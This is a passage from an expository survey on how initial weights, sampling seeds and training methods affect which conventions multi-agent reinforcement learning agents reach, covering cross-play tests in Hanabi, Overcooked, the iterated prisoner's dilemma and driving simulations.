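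*Entropy-Aware Model Initialization for Effective Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (*Entropy-Aware Model Initialization*, 2021) examined PPO on the Atari games Pong and Breakout, using a different software library. Random weights tended instead to give policies with low entropy, meaning they repeated one action most of the time. Learning failed more often when the initial entropy was lower.

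### Why behaviour has a different distribution from weights

Drawing weights from a simple distribution does not produce an equally simple distribution of policies. Different weights can give the same policy, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves it unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every action's score. Softmax also changes the distribution's shape. If log-odds follow a very wide normal distribution, most of the resulting probabilities are near 0 or 1.

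A larger difference is that a network applies the same output weights to h(x) in every situation, whereas in a table of separate probabilities, a preference in one situation gives no information about the others. Over random draws of the output weights, the correlation between the preferences in situations x and x′ equals the cosine of the angle between h(x) and h(x′). Situations that the untrained network represents similarly therefore start with similar preferences.

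In a prisoner's dilemma where each player remembers only the previous round, a player can face four situations, so there are 16 possible patterns of preferring cooperation or defection. Independent draws would give each pattern a probability of 1/16. If a network with normally distributed output weights instead has preferences with a correlation of 1/2 between every pair of situations, it is equally likely to prefer cooperation in 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them.

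| Starting preference | Independent draws | Network with correlation 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 6.25% | 20% |
| Grim trigger: cooperate only after mutual cooperation | 6.25% | 5% |
| Pavlov: cooperate only if both made the same choice | 6.25% | 3.3% |

Unconditional strategies become more common, and strategies that react to the partner become less common. Small initial weights in the output layer shrink these preferences but don't change their signs. Agents that usually take their highest-valued action therefore still act on them, however slight they are.

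Some correlations are negative. In a network with tanh units and zero biases, flipping the sign of every number in the observation flips the sign of every action's score, whatever the seed. If a car observes only the relative position of another car, its initial preferences when the other car is ahead on the left are the reverse of those when it is in the opposite position, behind on the right.

It therefore makes sense to judge an initialization scheme by the behaviour it produces, and *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) supports this. LeCun and orthogonal initialization draw weights by different rules, but when they gave similar distributions of initial actions, learning was almost identical in all the environments tested.

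### Separating starting weights from sampling

Agents differ mainly in their initial weights and the experience they happen to collect, which *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares to nature and nurture. Changing the random seed ordinarily changes both. To separate their effects, a researcher could draw several sets of initial weights and several sampling seeds, train a group of agents with every combination, and record which equilibrium each group reaches.

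Let A₀ be the chance that two runs agree when they share neither the weights nor the sampling seed. As in the lever game, this is the sum of the squared shares of runs at each equilibrium. Let A₁ be the chance of agreement for runs that share only their weights. The ratio

(A₁ − A₀)/(1 − A₀)

is 0 if knowing the weights says nothing about the outcome, and 1 if the weights determine it.

The reverse comparison, with a shared sampling seed and different initial weights, is harder to interpret. Two policies can turn the same random number into different actions, which lead to different observations. Runs that share a sampling seed can therefore have different experience, so low agreement between them would not show that experience is unimportant.

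In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) carried out part of this design with single agents on five simulated control tasks with unusually variable results. For each of ten combinations of starting weights and first experience, they trained two runs that shared nothing else. If some starts were better than others, the scores of the paired runs should have been correlated, but the correlation was close to zero. Ten pairs give only a rough estimate for one task, though the result was similar across all five. Much of the variation came from runs that failed early because their networks produced extreme actions, where the gradient almost vanishes. Combining several fixes cut the average standard deviation over 21 tasks by a factor of more than three.

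This is consistent with the Breakout experiment, in which Nagarajan and colleagues got widely different scores by changing only the starting weights. Changing the weights can be enough to change the outcome even if no set of weights is reliably good or bad, because a small change of any kind can grow into large differences during training.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect chance to matter after initialization. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that policy-gradient methods that converge fast with exact gradients must have some probability of failing when they learn from sampled actions. This holds even for a single agent choosing repeatedly among fixed options. An unlucky early sample can make an inferior action more probable, so the agent samples it again and stops trying the others.

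No multi-agent study appears to have run the full crossed design and recorded which equilibrium each run reached. Correlating the runs' scores would be a poor substitute for recording the equilibrium, because two groups of drivers can earn the same return while driving on opposite sides of the road. Current practice often makes it impossible to separate the effect of initial weights from that of other random choices. *TANDEM* (2026), a comparison of multi-agent training methods, uses one seed to control the starting weights, the sampling of actions and the order of the training data. It trains each method once with that seed, so its tests on 100 new environments compare individual trained policies and do not measure variation between training runs.

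Some studies of small games come closer. Shcherbinin and colleagues ran several seeds from each starting point on their grid of stag hunt policies. But they classified each point by whether at least half its seeds succeeded, which hides how often identical starts led to different equilibria.

### Initial values in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Researchers can control the starting point more directly in Q-learning. In a small game, a Q-learner can keep its Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from each action in each situation, in a table whose initial values the researchers set.

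*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) works out which initial Q-values lead from constant defection to cooperation. The two players remember one round and share a single Q-table. Always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov are all equilibria if future rewards are weighted heavily enough.

For a numerical example, suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1 each, a lone defector gets 4, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Rewards lose 20% of their value with each round of delay. Permanent mutual defection is then worth 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 15. Start the players just after a round of mutual defection, with defection rated higher in every situation and no exploration. Learning then goes through these steps:

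1. Both players keep defecting, so the only estimate that changes is the one for defecting after mutual defection. It falls towards 5. If cooperating in that situation started with a value above 5, it eventually looks better and both players try it.
2. They now alternate, cooperating after mutual defection and defecting after mutual cooperation. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation moves towards 9.4, its value under this alternation. If cooperating after mutual cooperation started above 9.4, it takes over.
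3. Both players now cooperate every round. The estimate for continuing to do so rises towards 15, so they never go back.

The full theorem also requires the initial value of cooperating after mutual defection to be below 9.4. The value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start below 15 and above the value of defecting after mutual defection. These conditions are optimistic because they initially value cooperation more highly than the players' experience has yet justified. Under them, the players reach Pavlov rather than grim trigger because they first learn to cooperate after mutual defection. When Bertrand and colleagues broke the conditions one at a time, the players did not reach Pavlov.

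Exploration makes the result probabilistic. Bertrand and colleagues prove that if learning steps are small enough and exploration is rare enough, the players very probably reach either Pavlov or the alternating strategy. They also held the optimistic starting values fixed and ran 100 seeds for each combination of step size and exploration rate. This is one half of the crossed design. Small values of both usually led to cooperation, but no run with an exploration rate of 0.2 did.

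In a deep Q-network, random weights determine the initial values, so they can't be set directly. Bertrand and colleagues instead trained the network for 500 iterations before self-play against a random partner that cooperated half the time. This taught the network to defect but made it overestimate the return from mutual defection. The agents then moved to Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. The theorem depends on the players sharing one table, although Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which separate learners still cooperated most of the time.

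Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, study two separate learners. The players distinguish only whether both cooperated in the last round or at least one defected, which keeps the analysis manageable. Each player has two Q-values for each of these situations, so a starting point consists of eight values. The discount factor sets how much future rewards count. In an intermediate range of it, there is one equilibrium where both players use grim trigger and another where both always defect. Outside that range, only constant defection is an equilibrium, and the starting values cannot change the outcome.

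The players keep their policies fixed for a long batch of rounds while they estimate the best response to each other. Each then moves its values a fraction α of the way to the new estimates, or sometimes skips the update. With α = 1, called a hard update, a player switches to its best response at once. With hard updates and uniformly random starting values, a quarter of runs reach grim trigger. For smaller α, Martucci and colleagues prove the share lies between 1/16 and 3/4, depending on the payoffs and the other settings.

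The size of α also affects whether the initial values or later chance determines the outcome. Random initial values make each player equally likely to begin with any of four strategies, which gives 16 pairs. Under hard updates, nine pairs always lead to defection and one always leads to grim trigger. The other six can lead to either, depending on which player is first to update alone. Two runs with the same initial values reach the same outcome 81% of the time, compared with 62.5% for unrelated runs, and the ratio defined above is 1/2. As α and the chance of skipping an update approach zero, the path becomes deterministic and the ratio rises to 1.

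In one of those six pairs, player 1 starts by always defecting and player 2 starts with grim trigger. Each player's best response is the other's strategy, so the outcome depends on who switches first, which in turn depends on the initial values. Let x be player 1's initial margin in favour of defecting after mutual cooperation, and y player 2's initial margin in favour of cooperating there. Learning moves these margins towards −a and −b, where a and b are positive. Player 1 switches first if x/a < y/b, and both players then end up with grim trigger.

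Martucci and colleagues calculate the probability of this as a/(2b) when a is less than b. This assumes that margins of every size are equally likely. But each margin is the difference between two uniform random values in the eight-number table, so small margins (weak preferences) are more likely than large ones. When a is half of b, their formula gives 25%, while the correct figure is 29%. The error is never more than about four percentage points, and their simulations fit the formula well.

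Slow updating can favour either equilibrium, depending on the gaps between the target values. For very patient players who rarely explore, with payoffs of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the theory predicts that the share reaching grim trigger is between 34% and 69%. In simulations with 2,000 runs per setting, the share in one case rose from 25% with hard updates to roughly 60% with slow updates. These simulations computed the best responses exactly, so they leave out errors from finite batches. Researchers have also varied initial values in pricing games, where cooperation between sellers means high prices for buyers.

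The starting point matters less in some other games. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) tested four algorithms in games where a sender with private information sends a signal and a receiver responds. When the game had a single, strict equilibrium, where any player who switched strategy alone would do worse, all four reached it reliably. In games with several pooling equilibria, where every type of sender uses the same signal, three of the four depended on initialization or converged only some of the time. PPO still converged reliably, though different seeds may have reached different equilibria.

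### Starting from observed behaviour

Lerer and Peysakhovich showed early on that examples of behaviour can change which convention deep multi-agent training reaches. They wanted to train an agent in simulation to join a group that already had a convention. In their traffic game, each driver sees nearby cars and the direction of its own goal, and training lasts 800,000 episodes.

The experiment does not show whether the starting weights led agents to drive on the left in some runs and on the right in others. Training used 40 parallel threads that updated the agents asynchronously, so the timing of the threads could also have affected a run.

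Their remedy, observationally augmented self-play, uses a small set of examples, each recording a situation and what a member of the existing group did in it. Training rewards both a high return and a high probability of the recorded actions. In the traffic game, 20 examples, two for each driver, were enough to lead new runs to the side of the road their future partners used. Imitating the same examples without self-play did not produce competent drivers.

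For the communication game, Lerer and Peysakhovich did 135 training runs. A new speaker could learn an existing language by imitation alone, since it only has to match three landmarks to three symbols. Imitation alone failed badly for new listeners, which also have to navigate. When self-play was added to a fairly small number of examples, listeners did well with their intended partners.

The stag hunt was a harder test because ordinary training never produced joint hunting. Lerer and Peysakhovich took examples from the hunters of 40 runs with altered rewards and used them to train new agents under the original rewards. With a moderate number of examples, the new agents often learned to hunt and earned nearly as much as two hunters trained together. The networks were therefore capable of joint hunting, and ordinary training failed to reach it because of where it started and how it explored.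 Because the examples stayed in the training objective throughout, the experiment does not show that a better start alone would have been enough.

Their theorem does concern only the starting policies. It uses best-response dynamics, in which two players take turns switching to the best reply to the other's current policy. Before learning begins, the experimenter overwrites parts of the random starting policies with choices observed in convention A. They prove that this never removes a starting point from A's basin of attraction, and that at least one possible observation adds new starting points to it.

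The key assumption is a form of strategic complements. If one player's policy moves closer to A, the other's best reply must also move closer to A or stay the same. A new policy counts as closer to A only if, in every situation, it makes either the same choice as the old policy or A's choice.

The proof has two steps. First, if a starting policy already leads to A, learning still ends at A after some of the policy's choices are replaced with A's, because by assumption every later reply is at least as close to A as it would have been. Second, replacing the choices of a policy outside the basin with A's, one situation at a time, eventually turns it into A, so at least one replacement must bring it into the basin. Observing the group in the situation where that happens would have the same effect, but other observations might not help.

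The assumption can fail when a partly adopted convention is worse than either complete one. If a driver keeps left on some streets and right on others, another driver's best reply might be to stop and wait, which is not part of either convention. The theorem also applies only to two players with tables of choices, whereas the traffic experiment used ten agents with neural networks.

Keeping the examples in force during training can also create an equilibrium that the original game did not have. Lerer and Peysakhovich illustrate this with five agents who each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that matches them. Normally all five settle on the same letter, but if a constraint forces one agent to choose A, the other four can settle on B. Gradually removing the weight on the examples would avoid this, but Lerer and Peysakhovich kept it fixed and saw no sign of the problem.

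*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (Tucker, Zhou and Shah, 2020) adds data that is easier to collect, a record of the group's actions without the situations that prompted them. A second network learns to tell these actions from the new agent's, and the new agent learns to fool it. This pushes the agent to use each action about as often as the group does. In three kinds of task, the method improved agreement with the group's convention, sometimes with as few as two examples that included both the situation and the action.

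The communication game shows why so few examples might be enough. Knowing which three symbols a group uses reduces the 6,840 possible languages to six, and two examples of a symbol with its landmark identify the right one. The benefit depends on how much the frequencies reveal, and Tucker and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative record can push the agent towards the wrong convention. Frequencies might not help at all in the traffic game, because drivers who keep left probably move in each of the four directions about as often as drivers who keep right.

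## Tests that pair agents from separate runs

The experiments above changed the starting point and recorded where training ended. Researchers can also pair agents from separate runs without changing how they are trained. This test requires only the agents' scores, so it suits large games, where nobody can list the equilibria or identify a convention from a network's weights.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

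Each entry in a cross-play matrix is the score of a first player from one run with a second player from another. A simple model shows what the average of the off-diagonal entries measures. Suppose a share fᵢ of runs adopts convention i, players with the same convention earn H, and players with different conventions earn L. As in the lever game, two runs agree with probability Σ fᵢ², so the expected cross-play score is

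L + (H − L) × Σ fᵢ².

For the nine equal levers, H is 1 and L is 0, so the formula gives the 1/9 calculated earlier.

The average cross-play return therefore depends on both how often runs agree and how much return they lose when they don't. If average cross-play return is half of self-play return, the runs may be split evenly between two conventions that fail completely when paired, or every pair of runs may lose half its return. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the return for each pair.

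*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog and can signal to Bob with a light. They score 10 if Bob guesses the pet correctly and −10 if he guesses wrong. In 10 self-play runs, some pairs learned to switch the light on for a dog and others for a cat. About half the entries in the matrix are therefore +10 and the rest are −10. With two equally common conventions, the formula gives −10 + 20 × ½ = 0, although no individual pair scored 0.

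The model treats any two conventions as either fully compatible or fully incompatible, but real policies don't always fit this division. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes two Overcooked teams that divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. Swapping cooks between the teams doesn't lower their scores, so cross-play correctly shows no difference between them.

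A low score is harder to interpret because it does not always mean that the agents' conventions clash. Sarkar and colleagues wanted a varied collection of conventions, so they considered training new agents to score badly with earlier ones. Such agents can learn to recognize a stranger by an odd opening move, such as putting a plate in an unusual place, and then sabotage the game. Ordinary self-play does not reward sabotage, but its agents can still fail with strangers for reasons other than a clash of conventions.

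### Hanabi and Other-Play

Most cross-play research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The team builds five coloured stacks, each from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. To give a hint, a player uses one of eight shared tokens and points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a wrong card. Because hints are scarce, strong teams give them extra meanings, called conventions, such as "play your newest card".

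In the 2020 paper that introduced the lever game, Hu and colleagues also trained agents for two-player Hanabi. They used four methods: the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which was then the strongest reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi self-play; SAD with Other-Play; SAD with an auxiliary task in which the network also predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown; and SAD with both additions. They trained 12 models per method, using four network architectures with three seeds each.

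| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Self-play scores hardly differ, but cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. One plain SAD agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card". If mismatched pairs scored zero, a cross-play score of 2.52 would correspond to nine or ten equally common conventions. This is only a rough estimate, because two agents can share some meanings and not others.

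Other-Play makes such codes useless during training. At the start of each episode, the program randomly relabels the colours for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue. The rules treat all colours alike, so the game stays the same. Self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²), whereas Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all relabellings φ. If a red hint meant "discard", the partner would apply that meaning to whichever colour it saw as red, and four times out of five that would be the wrong colour. A convention that gives every colour the same role works under all relabellings.

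Hu and colleagues prove that a policy's Other-Play score equals the return of two players who each pick at random among all its relabelled versions. Maximizing the score therefore prepares an agent for a partner that has learned the same policy except for the names of the colours, but not for one whose conventions differ in other ways. For example, one agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that doesn't change when the colours are relabelled.

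A single unusual run can greatly lower the average. The worst model trained with Other-Play alone averaged about 0.5 with its 11 partners, as calculated from the last two columns of the table. Each of the 12 models is in a sixth of all pairs, so this one lowered the average by three points. The worst model trained with the auxiliary task alone did equally badly, but the worst model trained with both Other-Play and the auxiliary task still averaged 20.

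The auxiliary task raised cross-play scores more than Other-Play did, although it does not involve relabelling. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the task encouraging agents to act on what they know about the cards. Runs can thus become more compatible without any direct attempt to remove arbitrary choices.

Hu and colleagues also tested two agents with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an agent trained with Other-Play and the auxiliary task, and one with a self-play agent from an earlier project. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and the self-play agent 9.15. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two.

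That is a large difference for a small trial, and chance alone would rarely produce it (p = 0.004). But the trial compared two whole training procedures, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from Other-Play. The scoring was also lenient, since teams that lost their last life kept the points for cards they had already played.

### How much the seed alone explains

The main objection to the 2.52 score is that it reflects differences in architecture as well as seed. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and only 12 of these pairs share an architecture. In the same paper, the self-play agent from the human trial scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed. *Off-Belief Learning* later reprinted the 2.52 with a warning that it is not directly comparable with results from a single architecture.

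Even so, the original results put an upper limit on the average score of pairs that differed only in seed. Hanabi scores cannot be negative, and the 66 average scores add up to about 166. If the 12 same-architecture pairs had scored all of these points, they would have averaged 13.9. So for plain SAD, changing only the seed lowered scores by at least ten points on average.

The score of 20.99 is consistent with this. Hu and colleagues chose that agent for its high cross-play score, so it is not typical of its group. It also may not have been a plain SAD agent, because it came from a project that had proposed the auxiliary task.

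Later experiments with a single architecture give a more direct answer. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained four seeds of one recurrent network, which remembers earlier turns. They used independent PPO, in which each player learns by PPO and treats the others as part of the environment. With an ordinary setting, the agents scored 24.51 in two-player self-play and 15.45 in cross-play.

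The loss was much greater in larger teams. When every player on a team came from a different run, the cross-play score fell to 3.57 with three players, 0.31 with four and 0.32 with five, while self-play scores stayed above 24. Under the simple model, n players all share a convention with probability Σ fᵢⁿ. With two equally common conventions, this probability is one half for two players and one eighth for four.

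The seed made no such difference in an earlier experiment. Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, trained five copies of Rainbow, a deep Q-learning agent, with identical settings. These agents averaged 18.55 in self-play and 18.80 in cross-play. The table lists the two-player results in which all runs of a method shared an architecture.

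| Method | Seeds | Self-play | Cross-play | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 5 | 18.55 | 18.80 | Canaan and colleagues |
| Independent PPO, entropy coefficient 0.01 | 4 | 24.51 | 15.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
| Independent PPO, entropy coefficient 0.05 | 4 | 24.48 | 24.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
| Other-Play with auxiliary task | 5 | 24.14 | 21.77 | *Off-Belief Learning* |

The entropy coefficient sets the size of a bonus for keeping action probabilities spread out. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 removed almost all of the gap, with the same game, network and learning algorithm. The seed's effect in Hanabi therefore depends on how the agents learn, as it did in the small games. Other-Play with the auxiliary task scored 22.07 in the mixed test and 21.77 here, so mixing architectures seems to have mattered little for it, although the two tests used different networks.

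It is not clear why the Rainbow runs agreed. Their network has no memory of anything before the last action, which might rule out elaborate conventions. But Forkel and colleagues found that networks without memory needed a much higher entropy coefficient than recurrent ones before their runs agreed. The Rainbow agents were also about six points weaker in self-play, so perhaps they had not learned the conventions that make stronger agents clash.

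Agents from separate runs of the same program can share habits that other players lack, so agreement between seeds may not make them good partners in general. The Rainbow agents agreed across seeds but did very poorly with simple rule-based players, the best of which score about 17 among themselves. Similarly, the self-play agent in Hu and colleagues' human trial scored 20.99 across seeds but 9.15 with people.

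### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

Two agents may also fail together because one leads the other into a situation it never encountered in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) isolates this cause in a variant of the pet game. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights one of two bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, depending on the pet. Bob sees which bulb is lit and can work out the pet from the bulb's number, whichever button Alice pressed.

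The task requires no convention, but 10 independently trained pairs still failed in cross-play. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so each Bob had learned about only a few bulbs. When a Bob was trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random, he guessed correctly with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues then tested whether the same thing happens in Overcooked. In each of five kitchens, they trained 10 PPO agents that differed only in their seed. To widen the agents' experience, they recorded games between all pairs of runs, saved every tenth state, and started each agent's self-play episodes from these states. They repeated this process ten times during training, but never trained agents from different runs together.

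| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, wider experience | Cross-play, wider experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, agents from separate ordinary runs already worked together almost perfectly. In the forced coordination kitchen, wider experience raised cross-play performance from 69% to 97% of self-play performance. Most of the original loss there came from unfamiliar states, and the runs had not settled on truly incompatible conventions.

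The evidence is weaker for the last two kitchens, where agents with wider experience still lost about a quarter of their self-play return when paired with agents from other runs. In the coordination ring, the new training also raised self-play by 55 points, so some of the improvement in cross-play reflects greater skill. The shared states might also have led the runs to develop similar habits, since an onion left on a certain counter shows where another team puts onions. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar states explain most of the gap in Overcooked, but incompatible conventions could account for much of the rest.

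The L in the formula can therefore reflect either of two problems. One is that the agents have learned incompatible conventions, like two drivers who cannot share a road because one keeps left and the other keeps right, however much experience each has. The other is that an agent faces a situation it never met in training. A cook who has never seen a plate on the wrong counter, for example, could learn to deal with it without changing any convention.

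### Different programs for the same method

Separate teams that agree on a training method will still implement it differently. Most cross-play tests vary only the seed, on the assumption that the result also applies to agents trained with different implementations. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested this assumption with Other-Play in the card game Yokai.

They began with three kinds of network and two entropy coefficients, then varied eight further details:

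- the initial weights (Xavier or orthogonal)
- the number of hidden layers
- the discount factor
- the number of batches per update
- the learning-rate schedule
- a limit on the size of the gradient
- a limit on changes to the value estimates
- a setting that controls how far ahead the algorithm looks when it judges an action

These choices produced the 22 implementations described earlier, with 176 policies in all. Each policy took up to nine hours to train on one graphics processor.

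The 11 implementations that passed the self-play filter, an average score of at least 5, all used recurrent networks. Their cross-play scores averaged 4.89 when the paired runs came from the same implementation and 4.85 when they came from different ones. The difference is negligible, although the 95% interval for the first average is 4.61 to 5.17, so the true gap could be a few tenths.

Equal averages do not mean that the runs agreed with one another. Let fᵢ and gᵢ be the shares of runs that adopt convention i under two implementations. Runs from different implementations then agree with probability Σ fᵢgᵢ. The average agreement within the two implementations is higher than this by

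½ Σ (fᵢ − gᵢ)².

This quantity is zero whenever both implementations produce the conventions in the same proportions, even if runs often reach different ones. Wolski and colleagues did find that cross-play scores fell into several clusters, as they would if runs had adopted a few different conventions.

The squares also make the test insensitive to small shifts in the shares. If one implementation splits evenly between two conventions and another splits 60–40, the gap in agreement is only one percentage point. Changing the weight initialization scheme could therefore alter the shares noticeably while barely affecting the comparison.

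The experiment supports using seeds as an easier substitute for separate implementations when estimating cross-play, but so far only for one game, one training method and one underlying algorithm. A single team also made all the variants from a list of known options, and independent programmers might differ in ways not on the list. For ordinary self-play in Hanabi, changing the entropy coefficient alone moved the cross-play score by nine points.

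### Driving agents with a shared starting policy

Some agents trained on a realistic task cooperate as well with agents from other training runs as with agents from their own. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani et al., 2026) presents NOMAD, a method for adapting a driving policy to a city without available recordings of human driving. A network first learns to imitate human drivers in one city, such as Boston. It then practises by self-play on a map of another, such as Singapore, where it is rewarded for reaching its goal and penalised for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty keeps its action probabilities close to those of the original imitator.

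Wang and colleagues trained five seeds for each of three pairs of cities and tested every pairing of seeds at 48 checkpoints (policies saved during training). The share of vehicles that reached their goals differed by at most half a percentage point between self-play and cross-play. At the most successful Boston-to-Singapore checkpoint, the share was 94.3% in both. A measure of how closely the vehicles' movements resembled human driving was also nearly the same.

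This is good evidence that separately adapted policies can share a simulated road, but it provides little evidence about the effect of random starting weights. All five runs began with the imitator's weights in the part of the network that chooses actions, and only the part that estimates future reward started from scratch. The seeds also affected which experience each run sampled, but this could do less to create new conventions because the penalty kept every run near the same policy.

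The map also fixed the most obvious convention, which side of the road to drive on, because its lanes have a direction and the program placed vehicles and their goals along them. In the traffic game of Lerer and Peysakhovich, nothing marked either side as correct, and agents from separate runs learned to drive on different sides.

Success also depended little on the other drivers. Half the test scenes contained three vehicles or fewer, and each lasted nine seconds. In Singapore, collisions occurred in only 3.9% of episodes even for the unadapted Boston policy, which failed far more often by leaving the road or running out of time. A clash of conventions could therefore easily have had little effect on the success rate.

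Wang and colleagues attribute the agreement to the human-driving policy and the penalty for departing from it. That is plausible, but testing it would require cross-play between runs that had neither. They trained such runs from random weights, and the agents reached their goals about 99% of the time in self-play, but the paper reports no cross-play scores for them.

Experiments in Hanabi provide more direct support. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) compared policies trained with different penalties for departing from a policy that imitates human players. Those with strong penalties played well with one another and used strategies close to the imitation policy's. The policy with no penalty did well with itself but poorly with the imitation policy, and its scores with other policies fell as their penalties increased. The policies differed in penalty size, so this comparison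 does not test seeds alone, but it does show that policies agreed more when they were penalized more strongly for departing from a common policy.

Language models may also benefit from a common background, since models that have all learned from human writing might interpret a hint in similar ways without having trained together. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Hanabi teams that combined one Grok 3 Mini agent with one or more o4-mini agents scored between the two models' self-play averages of 14.9 and 11.3. This evidence is preliminary, and it comes from mixing two different models, not two seeds of one model.

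### What makes runs agree

Separate runs are most likely to reach similar strategies when the task has few good ones. Gessler and colleagues explain the two Overcooked kitchens with almost no gap this way. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a similar pattern with five seeds per method. Self-play often settled on one strategy in the cramped room and forced coordination kitchens, but cross-play scores were very low in the coordination ring and counter circuit, which allow several solutions.

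When several good strategies exist, the training objective can still lead every run to the same one. A game with two levers, each worth 1, shows how an entropy bonus does this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the players' chances of choosing lever A, and let α be the entropy coefficient. Player 1's policy stops changing when

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) = (2p₂ − 1)/α,

and the same holds for player 2 with the roles reversed. Suppose player 2 leans towards A by a small amount ε, so that p₂ = ½ + ε. Player 1 then leans towards A by about ε/(2α). If α is below ½, this reply is larger than the original tilt, so the tilt grows into a convention. If α is above ½, each reply is smaller than the last and both players return to even play.

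Above the threshold, only one stable outcome remains, so the starting weights no longer affect the result. Forkel and colleagues prove that every cooperative game of the kind they study has such a threshold. Their theorem covers policies stored as tables and learning in infinitesimal steps with exact gradients. They expect it to hold for noisy updates too, but withdrew their proof of that part after finding a mistake in it.

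Self-play and cross-play scores can be equal even when agents coordinate no better than chance. In the two-lever game, players above the threshold choose at random and match half the time, so both scores are 0.5. The method helps only if the nearly random policies still favour a good action. Forkel and colleagues therefore have each agent take its most probable action after training, a step they call greedification.

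One of their examples shows when this works. Two players each choose one of three actions. The payoff is 2 if they match on either of the first two, −2 if they choose different ones of those two, and 1 if either player chooses the third. Agents trained together in ordinary self-play get 2, but agents paired from separate runs average 0 because half of the pairs clash. Above an entropy coefficient of about 1.1, every run favours the safe third action, and greedification then gives a payoff of 1 with any partner.

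An entropy bonus would not work in the original lever game. If all ten levers are about equally likely, each 1.0 lever is still worth slightly more than the 0.9 lever, so the most probable actions are the nine 1.0 levers, which agents from separate runs cannot tell apart. Other-Play avoids this problem by averaging over relabellings, but the designer has to supply the symmetries, which an entropy bonus does not require.

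In Hanabi, greedification recovers most of the self-play score lost to the bonus. Forkel and colleagues chose the coefficient of 0.05 from a first set of runs and then trained new seeds, so the cross-play score of 24.45 is not just the luckiest result of a search. In some Overcooked kitchens, cross-play was still improving at a coefficient of 0.50. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* reports low scores in the coordination ring and counter circuit with coefficients of at most 0.05, which may have been too small. But in Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

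*Off-Belief Learning* makes runs agree by changing how agents interpret one another. When an agent chooses an action, it assumes that a fixed policy, such as random play, produced all past actions, and that the policy it is learning will produce all future ones. A random player's hint that a card is green reveals only that the card is green, so the hint cannot acquire an arbitrary second meaning.

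Working backward from the last move shows that the result is unique and does not depend on the random initial weights. The fixed policy determines what an agent should believe at the last move, and these beliefs determine the value of each action. A softmax with a fixed temperature turns the values into probabilities, so there are no ties to break. These probabilities then determine the values one move earlier, and so on back to the start.

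The argument requires players to move in turn. If two players choose levers simultaneously, neither has a past action to interpret, and the method reduces to self-play. In Hanabi, five seeds averaged 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play without relying on conventions. Repeating the procedure, using each resulting policy as the next fixed policy, adds conventions in the same order in every run. After four rounds, the scores were 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. The small gap probably comes from imperfect training, since neural networks only approximate the beliefs and values in the proof.

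Separate runs can also settle on the same convention when a game still has several workable ones. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), the agent trained with Other-Play almost always hinted a card's rank to tell its partner to play it. *Off-Belief Learning* reports that Other-Play consistently produces the same habit, probably because relabelling scrambles the colours but not the ranks, so different rank hints can still carry different meanings.

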